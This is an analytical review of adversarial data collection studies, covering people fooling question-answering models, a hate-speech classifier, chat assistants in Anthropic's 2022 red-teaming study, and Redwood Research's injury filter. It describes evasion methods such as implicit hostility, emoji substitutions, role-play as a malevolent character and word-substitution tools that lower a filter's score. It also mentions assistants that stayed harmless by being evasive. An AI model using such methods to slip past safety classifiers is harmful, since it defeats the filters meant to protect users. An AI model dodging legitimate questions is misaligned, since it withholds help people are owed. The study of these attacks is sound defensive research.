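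This process produced 314,811 questions about SQuAD passages. The researchers trained RoBERTa on these questions, then on the human-written ones. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to attack either this model or one of three other RoBERTa models trained on different data. Workers attacked all four over the same period, which gives the comparison the kind of control that the fixed model provided in the twenty-round inference project.

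| Training data of the target | Workers | Questions | Verified error rate, averaged over workers | Verified error rate, all questions pooled | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 20.7% | 21.4% | 7.6 min |
| SQuAD and human adversarial questions | 40 | 798 | 17.6% | 15.5% | 10.3 min |
| The same, plus synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 32 | 820 | 8.8% | 6.7% | 28.0 min |
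| The same, plus 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 30 | 769 | 12.3% | 9.2% | 15.4 min |

The times in the last column are the average time per question divided by the pooled rate. Bartolo and colleagues prefer to average the rate across workers so that a few productive people don't dominate the result, and they also capped each worker at 50 questions. The human adversarial questions cut the hit rate by 15% on that average and by 28% on the pooled rate. With 30 to 40 workers per target, a difference of three points between averages could easily be due to chance. The effect of the first batch of synthetic questions is more convincing, since it at least halved the rate by both measures.

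Training on the larger batch seems to have made the model easier to fool than training on the smaller one did. The difference could be chance, because the two models scored almost the same on the old adversarial test sets. But those sets also didn't predict the size of the main improvement. On the questions originally written against RoBERTa, the first synthetic batch raised the score only from 53.1% to 58.0%, while people fooled the model half as often.

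Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each model failure that an expert confirmed. At the pooled rates, the expected bonus per question fell as the models improved, from about 11 cents against the basic model to 3 cents against the hardest one. Although this gave workers less financial reason to try hard, those facing the hardest model spent the longest on each question, 113 seconds compared with 97 for the basic model.

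The expert check did not remove every doubtful label. One question that fooled the hardest model asked which Harvard museum was specific to Mediterranean cultures. The confirmed answer is the Fogg Museum, which according to the passage emphasises British and French art as well as Italian. The passage also mentions a museum with artefacts from Middle Eastern excavations. The model chose a third museum and was probably wrong, but the question may not have a right answer. The 6.7% rate represents only about 55 confirmed failures, so a handful of such questions would noticeably change it.

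### Why the three studies do not form one curve

In the third study, *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used a stronger target, an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD and on both the human and synthetic adversarial questions. It was the best question-answering model on Dynabench at the time. For workers without an assistant, the model's verified error rate was 1.86%, and they needed 81 minutes (4,863 seconds) per confirmed failure.

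It is tempting to plot 59.4%, 47.1%, 44.0%, 20.7%, 17.6%, 8.8% and 1.86% as one steady decline, but the procedures differed too much.

| | *Beat the AI* | Synthetic-data study | *Models in the Loop*, without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 44.0% | 8.8% (6.7% pooled) | 1.86% |
| Target at that rate | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa with human and synthetic adversarial data added | ELECTRA with human and synthetic adversarial data added |
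| Failed attempts | Workers had to keep trying | Workers could submit them | Workers could submit them |
| Check behind the rate | None (a separate check tested whether people could answer the questions) | An expert reviewed each apparent success | Three other workers reviewed every question |
| Pay | $2.00 per task of up to five successes | $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 per confirmed failure | Equal base pay, plus a bonus per confirmed failure |
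| Passages | SQuAD | SQuAD | Other Wikipedia passages |

Results for one target show how much the procedure matters. RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD appears in both of the first two studies, with passages from the same collection. Workers beat it 44.0% of the time in the first study and 20.7% in the second. Allowing for questions that other people could not answer lowers the first figure to about 36%. The remaining gap of about 15 points is about as large as the difference between BiDAF and RoBERTa in the first study.

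The acceptance rule is a likely cause. In the first study, workers had to beat the model to make progress on the task. In the second, they could submit an easy question, collect the base pay and move on. Bartolo and colleagues consider the second rule better suited to evaluating models. The workers and the strictness of the checks also changed, and the studies do not show how much each change contributed.

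The drop from 8.8% to 1.86% is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it mainly to ELECTRA's greater robustness and to tighter control over the checking. The pooled figure of 6.7% is probably a fairer starting point, because the 1.86% does not appear to be an average over workers. From there, the rate still fell by more than two-thirds, while ELECTRA's advantage on the hardest old test set was only three points (61.0% against 58.0%). Either the old tests again understated an improvement, or the new checks and passages account for much of the drop.

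### How the writing assistant worked

At 81 minutes per failure, collecting 10,000 failures would take 13,500 hours of writing. *Models in the Loop* describes an assistant that drafts questions for the worker to use or change:

1. The worker highlights an answer in the passage. In some versions, a model suggests the answer too.
2. BART, trained on earlier human questions, generates possible questions for that answer. It prepares many in advance so that the worker does not have to wait.
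3. A program ranks the proposals and shows the worker the first one.
4. The worker accepts the question, edits it, asks for another or ignores the assistant and writes one from scratch. The worker may also change the answer.
5. The target answers the finished question, and the worker sees whether it failed.
6. Three other workers later check whether the question and answer are valid.

The researchers compared three ways of ranking the proposals. The first ranked highest the questions to which the generator assigned the highest probability, which favoured simple, well-formed ones. The second ranked highest the questions on which the target's answer overlapped least with the intended answer. These appeared to be failures by the target, though some were just bad questions. The third ranked questions by how uncertain the target was about its answer.

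Ranking questions by apparent failure lets a program do much of the search. The worker starts with a question that the target model seems to get wrong, then decides whether the question makes sense and repairs it if not. An automated attacker would submit the question without a worker's review.

Workers requested between 0.67 and 0.91 suggestions per question on average, depending on the setting, so they must have written some questions without any. They requested more when the assistant ranked suggestions by whether the model appeared to fail on them, and when it also suggested answers.

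### More failures, but no better training data

The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 workers to twenty settings and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. They then trained a fresh copy of ELECTRA on each set of questions and tested it. The table shows the main settings. In the assisted rows, the generator had been trained on the adversarial questions from the 2020 study. The last two columns give the ELECTRA models' overlap scores on the earlier questions written against RoBERTa and on MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets from other sources.

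| Help for the worker | Median time per question | Verified error rate | Time per confirmed failure | Score on RoBERTa questions | Score on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no target to beat | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 11,537 s | 21.1% | 52.0% |
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| Questions, ranked by likelihood | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 2,458 s | 29.8% | 56.8% |
| Questions, ranked by uncertainty | 72.1 s | 5.20% | 1,776 s | 27.0% | 55.7% |
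| Questions, ranked by apparent failure | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s | 28.1% | 56.7% |
| Questions and answers, ranked by likelihood | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s | 30.7% | 55.9% |
| Questions and answers, ranked by uncertainty | 49.9 s | 7.80% | 854 s | 30.6% | 56.3% |
| Questions and answers, ranked by apparent failure | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | 30.3% | 55.2% |

The times per failure are longer than the median times and error rates would imply, probably because a minority of questions took much longer than the median.

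Suggesting questions ranked by apparent model failure raised the verified error rate from 1.86% to 6.30% but saved no time per question. Suggesting answers as well raised the rate to 9.46% and made workers faster, so the time per confirmed failure dropped from 81 minutes to 11. A generator trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions reached a slightly higher rate, 9.53%, but took about 13 minutes per failure.

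Even with a program that put apparent failures first, more than nine in ten questions produced no confirmed failure. Many proposals may have been faulty questions that workers had to rewrite, and a given passage may have had no real failures left to find.

The settings with the most failures did not give the best training data. Among the settings that suggested answers from the adversarially trained generator, ranking by apparent failure had the highest verified error rate and the lowest score on both tests. Likelihood ranking produced far fewer failures but did slightly better on the RoBERTa questions. On MRQA, the best set overall was the one workers wrote against the target without an assistant. The best assisted set scored 58.4% and had a verified error rate of only 2.41%. Many of these differences are small, and 2,000 questions is a small training set, so the exact order may not mean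 much. But nothing in the results suggests that adding failures made the data more useful outside the adversarial tests.

The gains on the adversarial tests are also less impressive than they look, because the generator was trained on questions from the same dataset as those tests. Some of the improvement may come from the generator passing on that dataset's style, and a project without earlier adversarial questions could not expect the same benefit. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that the best assistant depends on which test is used to evaluate the trained model.

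The gap between making the target fail and producing useful training data was even clearer when workers had no model to beat. In this setting, the generator had learned only from ordinary SQuAD questions, though the program still ranked the suggestions by whether the target failed on them. The verified error rate was 4.02%, more than twice that of the unassisted workers who were trying to beat the target. Yet training on the resulting data gave scores of 20.0% on the RoBERTa questions and 54.3% on MRQA, compared with 26.9% and 58.8% for the unassisted workers' data.

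At an error rate of 1.86%, only about 40 of the 2,000 questions in the unassisted set fooled the target. Writing the questions without a target would have produced only about 25 fewer such questions, but the model trained on them scored almost 7 points lower on MRQA. So trying to fool the target seems to have improved even the questions that did not fool it. Kaushik and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion.

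### Trained writers against a strong model

In May 2022, teams of trained writers tried to fool a similar model in the contest that Kovatchev and colleagues entered. Under the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), the winner would be the team whose 100 questions produced the highest verified model error rate. Teams could practise against the same model without limit, on other passages. They could not withdraw a question after submitting it, and an expert would check the results. The model was the best on Dynabench at the time, and Romero Diaz and colleagues trace it to the synthetic-data study, so it was probably the same ELECTRA model that the crowdworkers had faced, or a closely related one.

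Kovatchev and colleagues ranked first with a 62% success rate. Romero Diaz and colleagues, three people with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing, had 45 clear successes among their 100 questions. They counted another 10 in which the model was wrong but the overlap rule scored its answer as correct, and 2 in which the platform credited them by mistake. Both teams' figures predate the expert check. But even if the expert had rejected half of the first team's successes, its rate would have been 31%, compared with 1.86% for crowdworkers alone and 9.46% for crowdworkers with the best assistant in the table.

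In its pilot, the first team studied the target model's shortcuts. Given a passage about the Texas colonist Stephen Austin, the model confidently answered that he had won a Golden Globe for best actor in 1997. It tended to pick a prominent name or date of the right type, which often works in a short passage. The team looked for passages where this shortcut would fail. One passage said that a radio show moved to new venues in October 1934 and on June 13, 1936. Asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, the model chose the venue it moved to in 1936. The model handled most other question types well, and only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time.

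This success took a lot of time. The three-person team recorded its hours, and when one person worked alone, 49 questions took almost nine hours, or about 11 minutes each. Of those questions, 21 succeeded, a rate of 43%, which is about 23 times the crowdworkers' rate. However, crowdworkers typically spent about a minute on each question, so the trained writers were only about three times as fast per success, taking 26 minutes compared with 81. Crowdworkers with the best assistant took 11 minutes per success. The comparison is rough, since the trained writers' successes were unverified and their hours probably included time on passages they skipped.

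The two teams disagreed about group work. Kovatchev and colleagues thought that their attacks worked better with more people present, because each person had different ideas about the model. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that groups of three did worse than pairs. Pairs had a success rate of 51% and used 46 minutes of combined working time per success, while groups of three had a rate of 36% and used 74 minutes. However, their groups were small and changed from session to session, and only 14 questions came from groups of three. A group is also more likely to help when the aim is the highest success rate on exactly 100 questions than when it is the most model failures per hour.

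Both teams worried about how natural their questions were. Romero Diaz and colleagues had one question that began "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and went on for another seventeen words. They expected such questions to become longer and stranger as models improved, because a writer whose answer must be copied from a short passage has few other ways to make the task hard. They thought tasks with free-form answers might be a better use of human attackers. Kovatchev and colleagues were more optimistic. They argued that someone who cannot see the passage might well ask an assistant where a show was on a given date, which defends the radio question but hardly the one about Buffy.

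### Do suggestions steer what people write?

*Models in the Loop* contains some indirect evidence that the assistant's training data influenced what workers wrote. Models trained on questions collected with a SQuAD-trained assistant did best on SQuAD, and those trained on questions collected with an adversarially trained assistant did best on the hardest adversarial tests. Bartolo and colleagues treat a higher verified error rate as a sign of more diverse data, but this is a weak measure because a worker could cause many model errors by repeatedly accepting the same kind of suggestion.

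*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a later, preregistered experiment on a different task, in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others saw none. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of the workers on the excerpt. With GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to 81–87%. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

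The suggestions did not save time either. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the helped groups also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. Those groups did feel more confident about their answers.

Labelling themes is a matter of judgement, and a suggested label is often defensible. An answer in a passage is easier to verify, so the effect on question writers may be much smaller. The risk is greatest when the assistant suggests the answer as well as the question, because a worker who accepts a plausible but wrong answer makes the model appear to fail. The people who check the questions may also be influenced if they see the proposed answer first. In *Beat the AI*, the checkers had to answer the question themselves, which should protect against this better than asking them whether a given answer looks valid.

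An assistant can also supply information and let the writer compose the question. In another talk at the 2022 DADC Workshop, summarised in its proceedings, Jordan Boyd-Graber described a tool that searches for relevant material while experienced quiz writers work on their questions. Computer systems beat the best human players on ordinary questions but struggled with questions written using this tool. Boyd-Graber argued that searching brings up more varied information and makes better use of the writers' expertise.

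## Trained annotators against a hate-speech classifier

A hate-speech classifier can fail by missing abuse or by flagging harmless text, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had twenty trained annotators write both hateful and harmless texts to fool a classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of four rounds. It got 54.7% of the entries wrong in round 1, 34.3% in round 2, 27.8% in round 3 and 27.7% in round 4.

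The annotators earned £16 an hour, roughly 50% above the local living wage. Unlike the bonuses for each success in earlier projects, hourly pay gave them no financial reason to submit doubtful examples. Two experts on online hate oversaw the work, and annotators had a half-day training session and a daily meeting. Vidgen and colleagues kept the team small because training annotators and protecting their welfare took a lot of effort.

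The annotators targeted a RoBERTa model first trained on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets. An entry counted as hateful if it was abusive toward people because of a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Main guidance | Free invention | Lists of known weaknesses | Real online hate as inspiration, no templates | The same, plus an assigned target group |
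| Total error rate | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Agreement between checkers (Krippendorff's alpha) | Not reported | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Entries sent to an expert | 1,011 | 760 | 981 | 967 |

### How the task changed between rounds

In round 1, annotators relied on their own ideas and the classifier's live predictions. For round 2, the researchers gave them 22 "pivots", known weaknesses taken from earlier research. Pivots for hateful entries included odd spellings, rhetorical questions, and praise followed by a caveat. Pivots for harmless entries included swearing, replies that challenge hatred, and words with two meanings, as in a complaint about "the black cat down the road".

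From round 2 onwards, annotators produced half of the entries by changing an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council". They made these edits without seeing the classifier's answers. The published error rates appear to include the edits, since the overall figure of 36.6% matches the average over all 41,255 entries. Some of the fall in error rate after round 1 may therefore be due to half of the later entries being written without feedback. Kiela and colleagues give a higher overall rate, 43.9%, for the same number of entries, and it is unclear why.

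In round 2, annotators also produced many near-copies by reusing one sentence pattern and changing only the group, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise the classifier's error rate on their entries. The classifier could easily learn such patterns, so the researchers banned them. Because other annotators had written unrealistic entries to fit their assigned pivots, the researchers asked everyone in round 3 to start from real hateful content online and alter it substantially. In round 4, each annotator also received a target group, searched forums relevant to it and looked for harmless texts that might confuse the classifier, such as neutral discussions of the group.

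### Why the error rate stopped falling

The classifier appears to have almost stopped improving on the test sets. After each round, Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of the entries for testing, about half of them from annotators whose work was not in the training data. The scores below are macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two labels equal weight.

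| Classifier | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 target | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 target | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 target | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 target | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The round 3 target beat its predecessor by 11 to 14 points on the last three test sets. The round 4 target scored within about a point of the round 3 target on every set, and was worse on one.

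The two classifiers also had nearly the same training data. When training the round 3 target, the researchers repeated the round 2 entries 100 times to give them more weight. For the next target, they added the round 3 entries only once, because heavier weighting did no better on held-out data. These new entries made up less than 1% of the training mixture. Because the targets were so similar, one would expect the error rate to stay level even if the annotators and their guidance had not changed.

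Vidgen and colleagues argue that the annotators became more skilled, so the error rate understates how much the classifier improved. The table offers slight support for this, since the round 3 target scored about two points lower on round 4 entries than on round 3 entries. However, ten of the twenty annotators joined only for the last four weeks, so the team may have had less experience on average by the end. If some annotators had kept attacking the round 3 target during round 4, the comparison would have been much clearer.

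The errors also shifted between hateful and harmless entries, which the level total doesn't show. The paper's text and table disagree about which error rates belong to which group, but the separate rates for each type of hate show which is which. The classifier got about 30% of hateful entries wrong in round 2, 35% in round 3 and 32% in round 4, compared with about 39%, 20% and 24% of harmless entries. The whole fall in the error rate after round 2 therefore came from harmless entries.

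The changes in guidance probably made hateful entries harder. The round 3 target did much better than the round 2 target on the later test sets, yet hateful entries fooled it more often, just as annotators stopped using templates and began using real online material. The increase in errors on harmless entries in round 4 also fits the instruction to look for difficult ones. Most likely, the rate at which annotators fooled the classifier stayed level because the classifier stopped improving, and the guidance affected which entries it got wrong.

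How often annotators fool a model depends heavily on the kind of attack. In a sequel, *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked ten trained annotators to fool a newer model, trained on all four rounds, with entries containing emoji. The error rate on original entries rose by 35 points to over 60%, which more than reversed the fall over the first four rounds. Retraining the model on one round of emoji entries lowered the rate by 24 points, but adding a second round lowered it by only one more. Here too, the researchers had repeated the first new batch 100 times in training and used the second only once.

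The classifier did well by ordinary standards, even though its progress against human attackers levelled off. Accuracy on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, rose from 60% for the first target to 95% for the last. This overstates the progress somewhat, since the pivots target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck. The detector released from the project also did well on unfamiliar text. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on text written by six language models, and the project's detector came third with a macro F1 of 82.5.

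### Implicit hostility survived

Vidgen and colleagues recorded the type of hate from round 2 onwards. The percentages below are the share of each type that the classifier got wrong.

| Type of hate | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 2–4 together | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hostility ("animosity") | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% | 46.4% | 3,439 |
| Explicit attacks and insults | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 28.3% | 9,907 |
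| Dehumanising language | 25.5% | 27.9% | 21.1% | 24.8% | 906 |
| Threats | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 606 |
| Support for hateful people, groups or acts | 53.8% | 59.6% | 49.2% | 55.4% | 207 |

Implicit hostility fooled the classifier about two and a half times as often as threats did. Threats usually contain a violent verb and a named target, but implicit hostility, such as a sarcastic compliment, may contain no hostile words. The error rate was even higher for entries supporting hateful people, groups or acts, but annotators wrote few of these.

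Annotators also shifted towards the kinds of entries that fooled the classifier. Between rounds 2 and 4, the number of threats fell from 376 to 82, while implicit entries rose from 758 to 1,475. Implicit hostility accounted for about 9% of the classifier's errors in round 2 and 23% in each of the next two rounds. Kirk and colleagues saw the same shift with emoji. Annotators began by replacing the name of a group or a slur with an emoji, then turned to irony, satire and mockery once the retrained model recognised those substitutions.

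*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) and *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) both use the dataset to evaluate implicit-hate detection, but only 23% of its hateful entries with a recorded type are implicit hostility. A detector could do fairly well on the dataset while missing most of these implicit entries.

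### How many late errors are disputed judgements?

From round 2 onwards, three to five other annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, and one checked each edit. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two answers are equally common, chance disagreement is 50%, so two checkers disagree about 9% of the time at an alpha of 0.815 and about 24% of the time at 0.52.

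This disagreement covers more than whether an entry is hateful. Checkers could also flag an entry as unrealistic or object to the recorded type or target of hate, and the calculation treats a flag as a rejection. Stricter attention to realism after round 2 could have lowered alpha by itself.

The number of expert reviews gives a rough upper limit on how many of the classifier's errors were seriously disputed. An original entry went to an expert if at least two checkers rejected or flagged it, and an edit went if its single checker did. Experts reviewed about 970 entries in each of the last two rounds, while the classifier made about 2,800 errors in each. Even if every reviewed entry had fooled the classifier, only about a third of the errors would have been disputed, compared with 22% in round 2. The true share is probably lower, because some of the reviewed edits had not fooled it. However,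 this count leaves out original entries that only one checker rejected or flagged.

Vidgen and colleagues link the fall in agreement to the growth in implicit hostility, which they say tends to cause more disagreement. Other research is mixed. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), three crowdworkers sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of them. But *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) reports higher agreement on implicit than on explicit hate, contrary to its researchers' expectations.

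The growth in implicit entries also seems too small to explain the whole fall in agreement. Even if checkers agreed on implicit entries no better than chance, the rise in those entries' share of errors from 9% to 23% would account for only about half of the extra disagreement. Real online material may explain some of the rest, since people who post hateful content often leave their meaning ambiguous.

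The emoji project suggests that the instructions matter more. Kirk and colleagues required every entry to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. By their last round, implicit hostility made up 28% of hateful entries, about the same as in round 4 of the earlier project, yet agreement on original entries stayed above 0.9. They measured agreement with a different statistic, Randolph's kappa, so the levels are not directly comparable, but agreement in their project did not fall as the entries became more implicit. Annotators still fooled the model with well over a third of their original entries, so disputed labels cannot explain all of the classifier's errors on implicit hate.

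*Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) points out that searching for inputs on which an annotator and a model disagree may collect too many ambiguous ones, while strictly filtering for high agreement may leave too few. Either could bias a model trained on the results. Outsiders would find it difficult to recount the disputes in the four-round project, because each released entry is linked only to the annotator who wrote it, although an expert may have changed the label (*AnnoBERT*, 2022).

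### Did experts become essential?

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues predicted that linguists skilled at "exploring the decision boundaries of machine learning models will become essential". A decision boundary separates inputs that a model labels differently. Kiela and colleagues noted that in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, fewer than one in ten of crowdworkers' attempts produced a verified model error. They expected experts to succeed much more often at first, but thought that retraining would quickly lower the experts' success rate too.

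The hate-speech project fits the second part fairly well, since the classifier's error rate halved after two retrainings. It is weaker evidence for the first part. The final error rate of 27.7% is much higher than the crowdworkers' rate in *Adversarial NLI*, but the tasks, checks and ways of counting differ, and no untrained group attacked the same classifier. The annotators also weren't specialist linguists. Kiela and colleagues say they hired trained analysts because online hate is complex, which is a reason to use experts even against a weak model.

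Expert oversight may have mattered more than the annotators' own expertise. The experts supplied the pivots, banned the use of templates, sent annotators to real material and settled disputed labels. In *Adversarial NLI*, crowdworkers mostly had to work out for themselves what fooled the model.

Parrish, Huang and colleagues tested this kind of guidance in a controlled experiment (*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, 2021). They divided 121 crowdworkers into three groups, which wrote sentence-inference examples over five weekly rounds. One group worked without guidance. For the other two, linguists looked for shortcuts in the data after each round, banned words that gave away the answer and offered small bonuses for harder constructions. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

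Models scored about 5 points lower on the guided groups' examples than on the unguided group's. Agreement was also slightly lower, at 0.64 and 0.63 compared with 0.71. Training on the guided examples did not make models more accurate on other datasets or on adversarial tests, and the chatroom made no measurable difference. The workers were not trying to fool a live model, so the experiment does not test the prediction directly, but it suggests that expert guidance can make crowdworkers' examples somewhat harder without making them better training data.

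The best early support for the prediction comes from question answering, where a university team, Kovatchev and colleagues, fooled a model far more often than crowdworkers had. The team attributed its success to a systematic approach, linguistic knowledge and collaboration. Later projects hired experts for a different purpose, to write exam questions that few other people could answer.

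## Paid contractors against the first chat assistants and a safety filter

A classifier or a question-answering model fails when its answer is wrong, so a more capable model usually fails less often. A chat assistant can also fail by giving a correct answer, for example to someone who asks how to cheat an employer. A more capable assistant would not obviously avoid this kind of failure, and its answer may be more harmful.

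In 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack chat assistants of different sizes and with different safety measures. The same year, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid contractors to try to get descriptions of injuries past a filter that was supposed to catch all of them.

### Twelve assistants under attack

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave workers two chances per turn and gave the researchers data on which replies people find harmful. Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned the assistants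 at random and did not tell workers which one they were attacking.

The assistants came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. Two of the types used a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. This model was trained on the workers' choices in attacks on the largest prompted assistant.

| Type of assistant | How it works | Attacks | Effect of size on self-rated success | Effect of size on harmlessness score |
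|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that sees one sample conversation | 5,152 | No clear trend | Flat |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 | No clear trend | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and offers the two that score as least harmful | 3,981 | No clear trend | Flat |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training teaches the prompted model to write replies that score well | 7,871 | No clear trend | Larger models score better |

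The score for a conversation was the lowest that any of the assistant's replies received.

### Size alone did not help

The largest plain model had 19 times as many parameters as the smallest but was no harder or easier to attack. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised that it wasn't easier, because their earlier work had typically found that larger models produce more toxic text. Only the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as their size increased, and only according to the harmlessness score.

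The preference model's score is a biased measure of the RLHF assistants because they were trained to score well on it. A larger assistant may simply be better at learning to produce responses that score highly. The workers' own ratings don't have this problem, and they showed no clear improvement with size, but they are noisy and a real improvement could have gone undetected. The larger RLHF assistants were also trained with larger preference models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assistant's size.

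At these sizes, scale without safety training did not protect an assistant. This finding is more secure than the claim that safety training works better on larger models, which only one measure supports.

The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger. It was the hardest type of model to attack by the workers' ratings, and only the largest RLHF assistant matched its harmlessness score. However, the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. An assistant that dodged every question would have a hit rate of zero but be useless, so an assistant's hit rate means little without a measure of its helpfulness.

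The prompted assistants did worse than expected. The 14 sample conversations had worked well on a fixed test of toxicity, especially for the largest model, but they made no discernible difference against people. The largest prompted assistant even had a worse harmlessness score than the largest plain one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed test's prompts were less adversarial than a live conversation.

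Newer assistants have usually been larger and more heavily trained for safety than the ones they replaced. When the hit rate falls from one generation to the next, these results suggest that greater general capability may not be the only cause.

### Who succeeded, and who decided

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Nearly half of all attacks were on the largest prompted assistant, because the researchers needed that data to train the preference model. The 35% is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks succeeded against the assistants with stronger safety measures. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so a self-rated success took at most about 17 minutes on average. The crowdwork cost at least $60,000, or about $4.40 per self-rated success.

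About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. A change in who takes part could therefore easily change the hit rate. Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model to control for each worker's skill, how harmful the worker's goal was, and the recruitment platform, and their main results held.

Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. This removed the incentive to exaggerate a success but rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting word about one group after another, much as the hate-speech annotators had done before their supervisors banned templates.

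To check whether others agreed with the workers' ratings, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, 500 on the largest prompted assistant and 500 on the largest RLHF assistant. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, another agreement measure, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and lower ratings as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

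If a third of attacks succeed, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters disagree on about 23% of attacks. This is partly because Ganguli and colleagues chose to leave the definition of "harmful" to each person's judgement. A difference of a few percentage points between the attack success rates for two assistants would be hard to interpret when raters disagree this often.

The raters may not have had the knowledge to judge some replies. Someone without the relevant training cannot tell whether an assistant's instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and the assistants invented some of the addresses they gave. An attacker could reasonably have counted a reply with an invented address as a success.

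The attacks also missed some kinds of failure. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but this kind of attack does not appear in the released dataset. The researchers also saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. Tens of thousands of attempts can miss a whole class of failures when the people making them have similar ideas, and the hit rate does not measure this.

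### A filter that should never fail

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a story generator that must never describe a character getting injured as a harmless stand-in for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The generator reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A filter then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. Injuries include anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

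The target model was the filter, which had only 304 million parameters. The researchers set it to block any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. At that setting it also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This was a minor drawback, because the generator could always propose another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

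The researchers attacked the filter in three stages and trained a new version after each:

1. Contractors wrote stories in which someone was hurt but the filter's score stayed low. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote existing stories with the help of a software tool, which added 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements that fit the sentence, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor had to judge whether the story still made sense and still described an injury. Crowdworkers in the question-answering studies split the work with their writing assistants in a similar way.

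Contractors could submit a story only if they thought it described an injury, but the labellers often disagreed. The labellers marked 46% of the training examples written without the tool as injurious, and 62% of those written with it. The 46% figure is close to the share of apparent errors that checkers confirmed in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*.

### Minutes per failure

To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors attacking the original and final filters, with and without the tool. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

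| | Original filter | Final filter, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time per failure, both with and without the tool. The tool cut the time by about a third against the original filter and two-fifths against the final one, much less than the tenfold speed-up the team had informally guessed earlier. It did not cancel the effect of the training, because contractors with the tool still needed longer against the final filter than unaided contractors had needed against the original.

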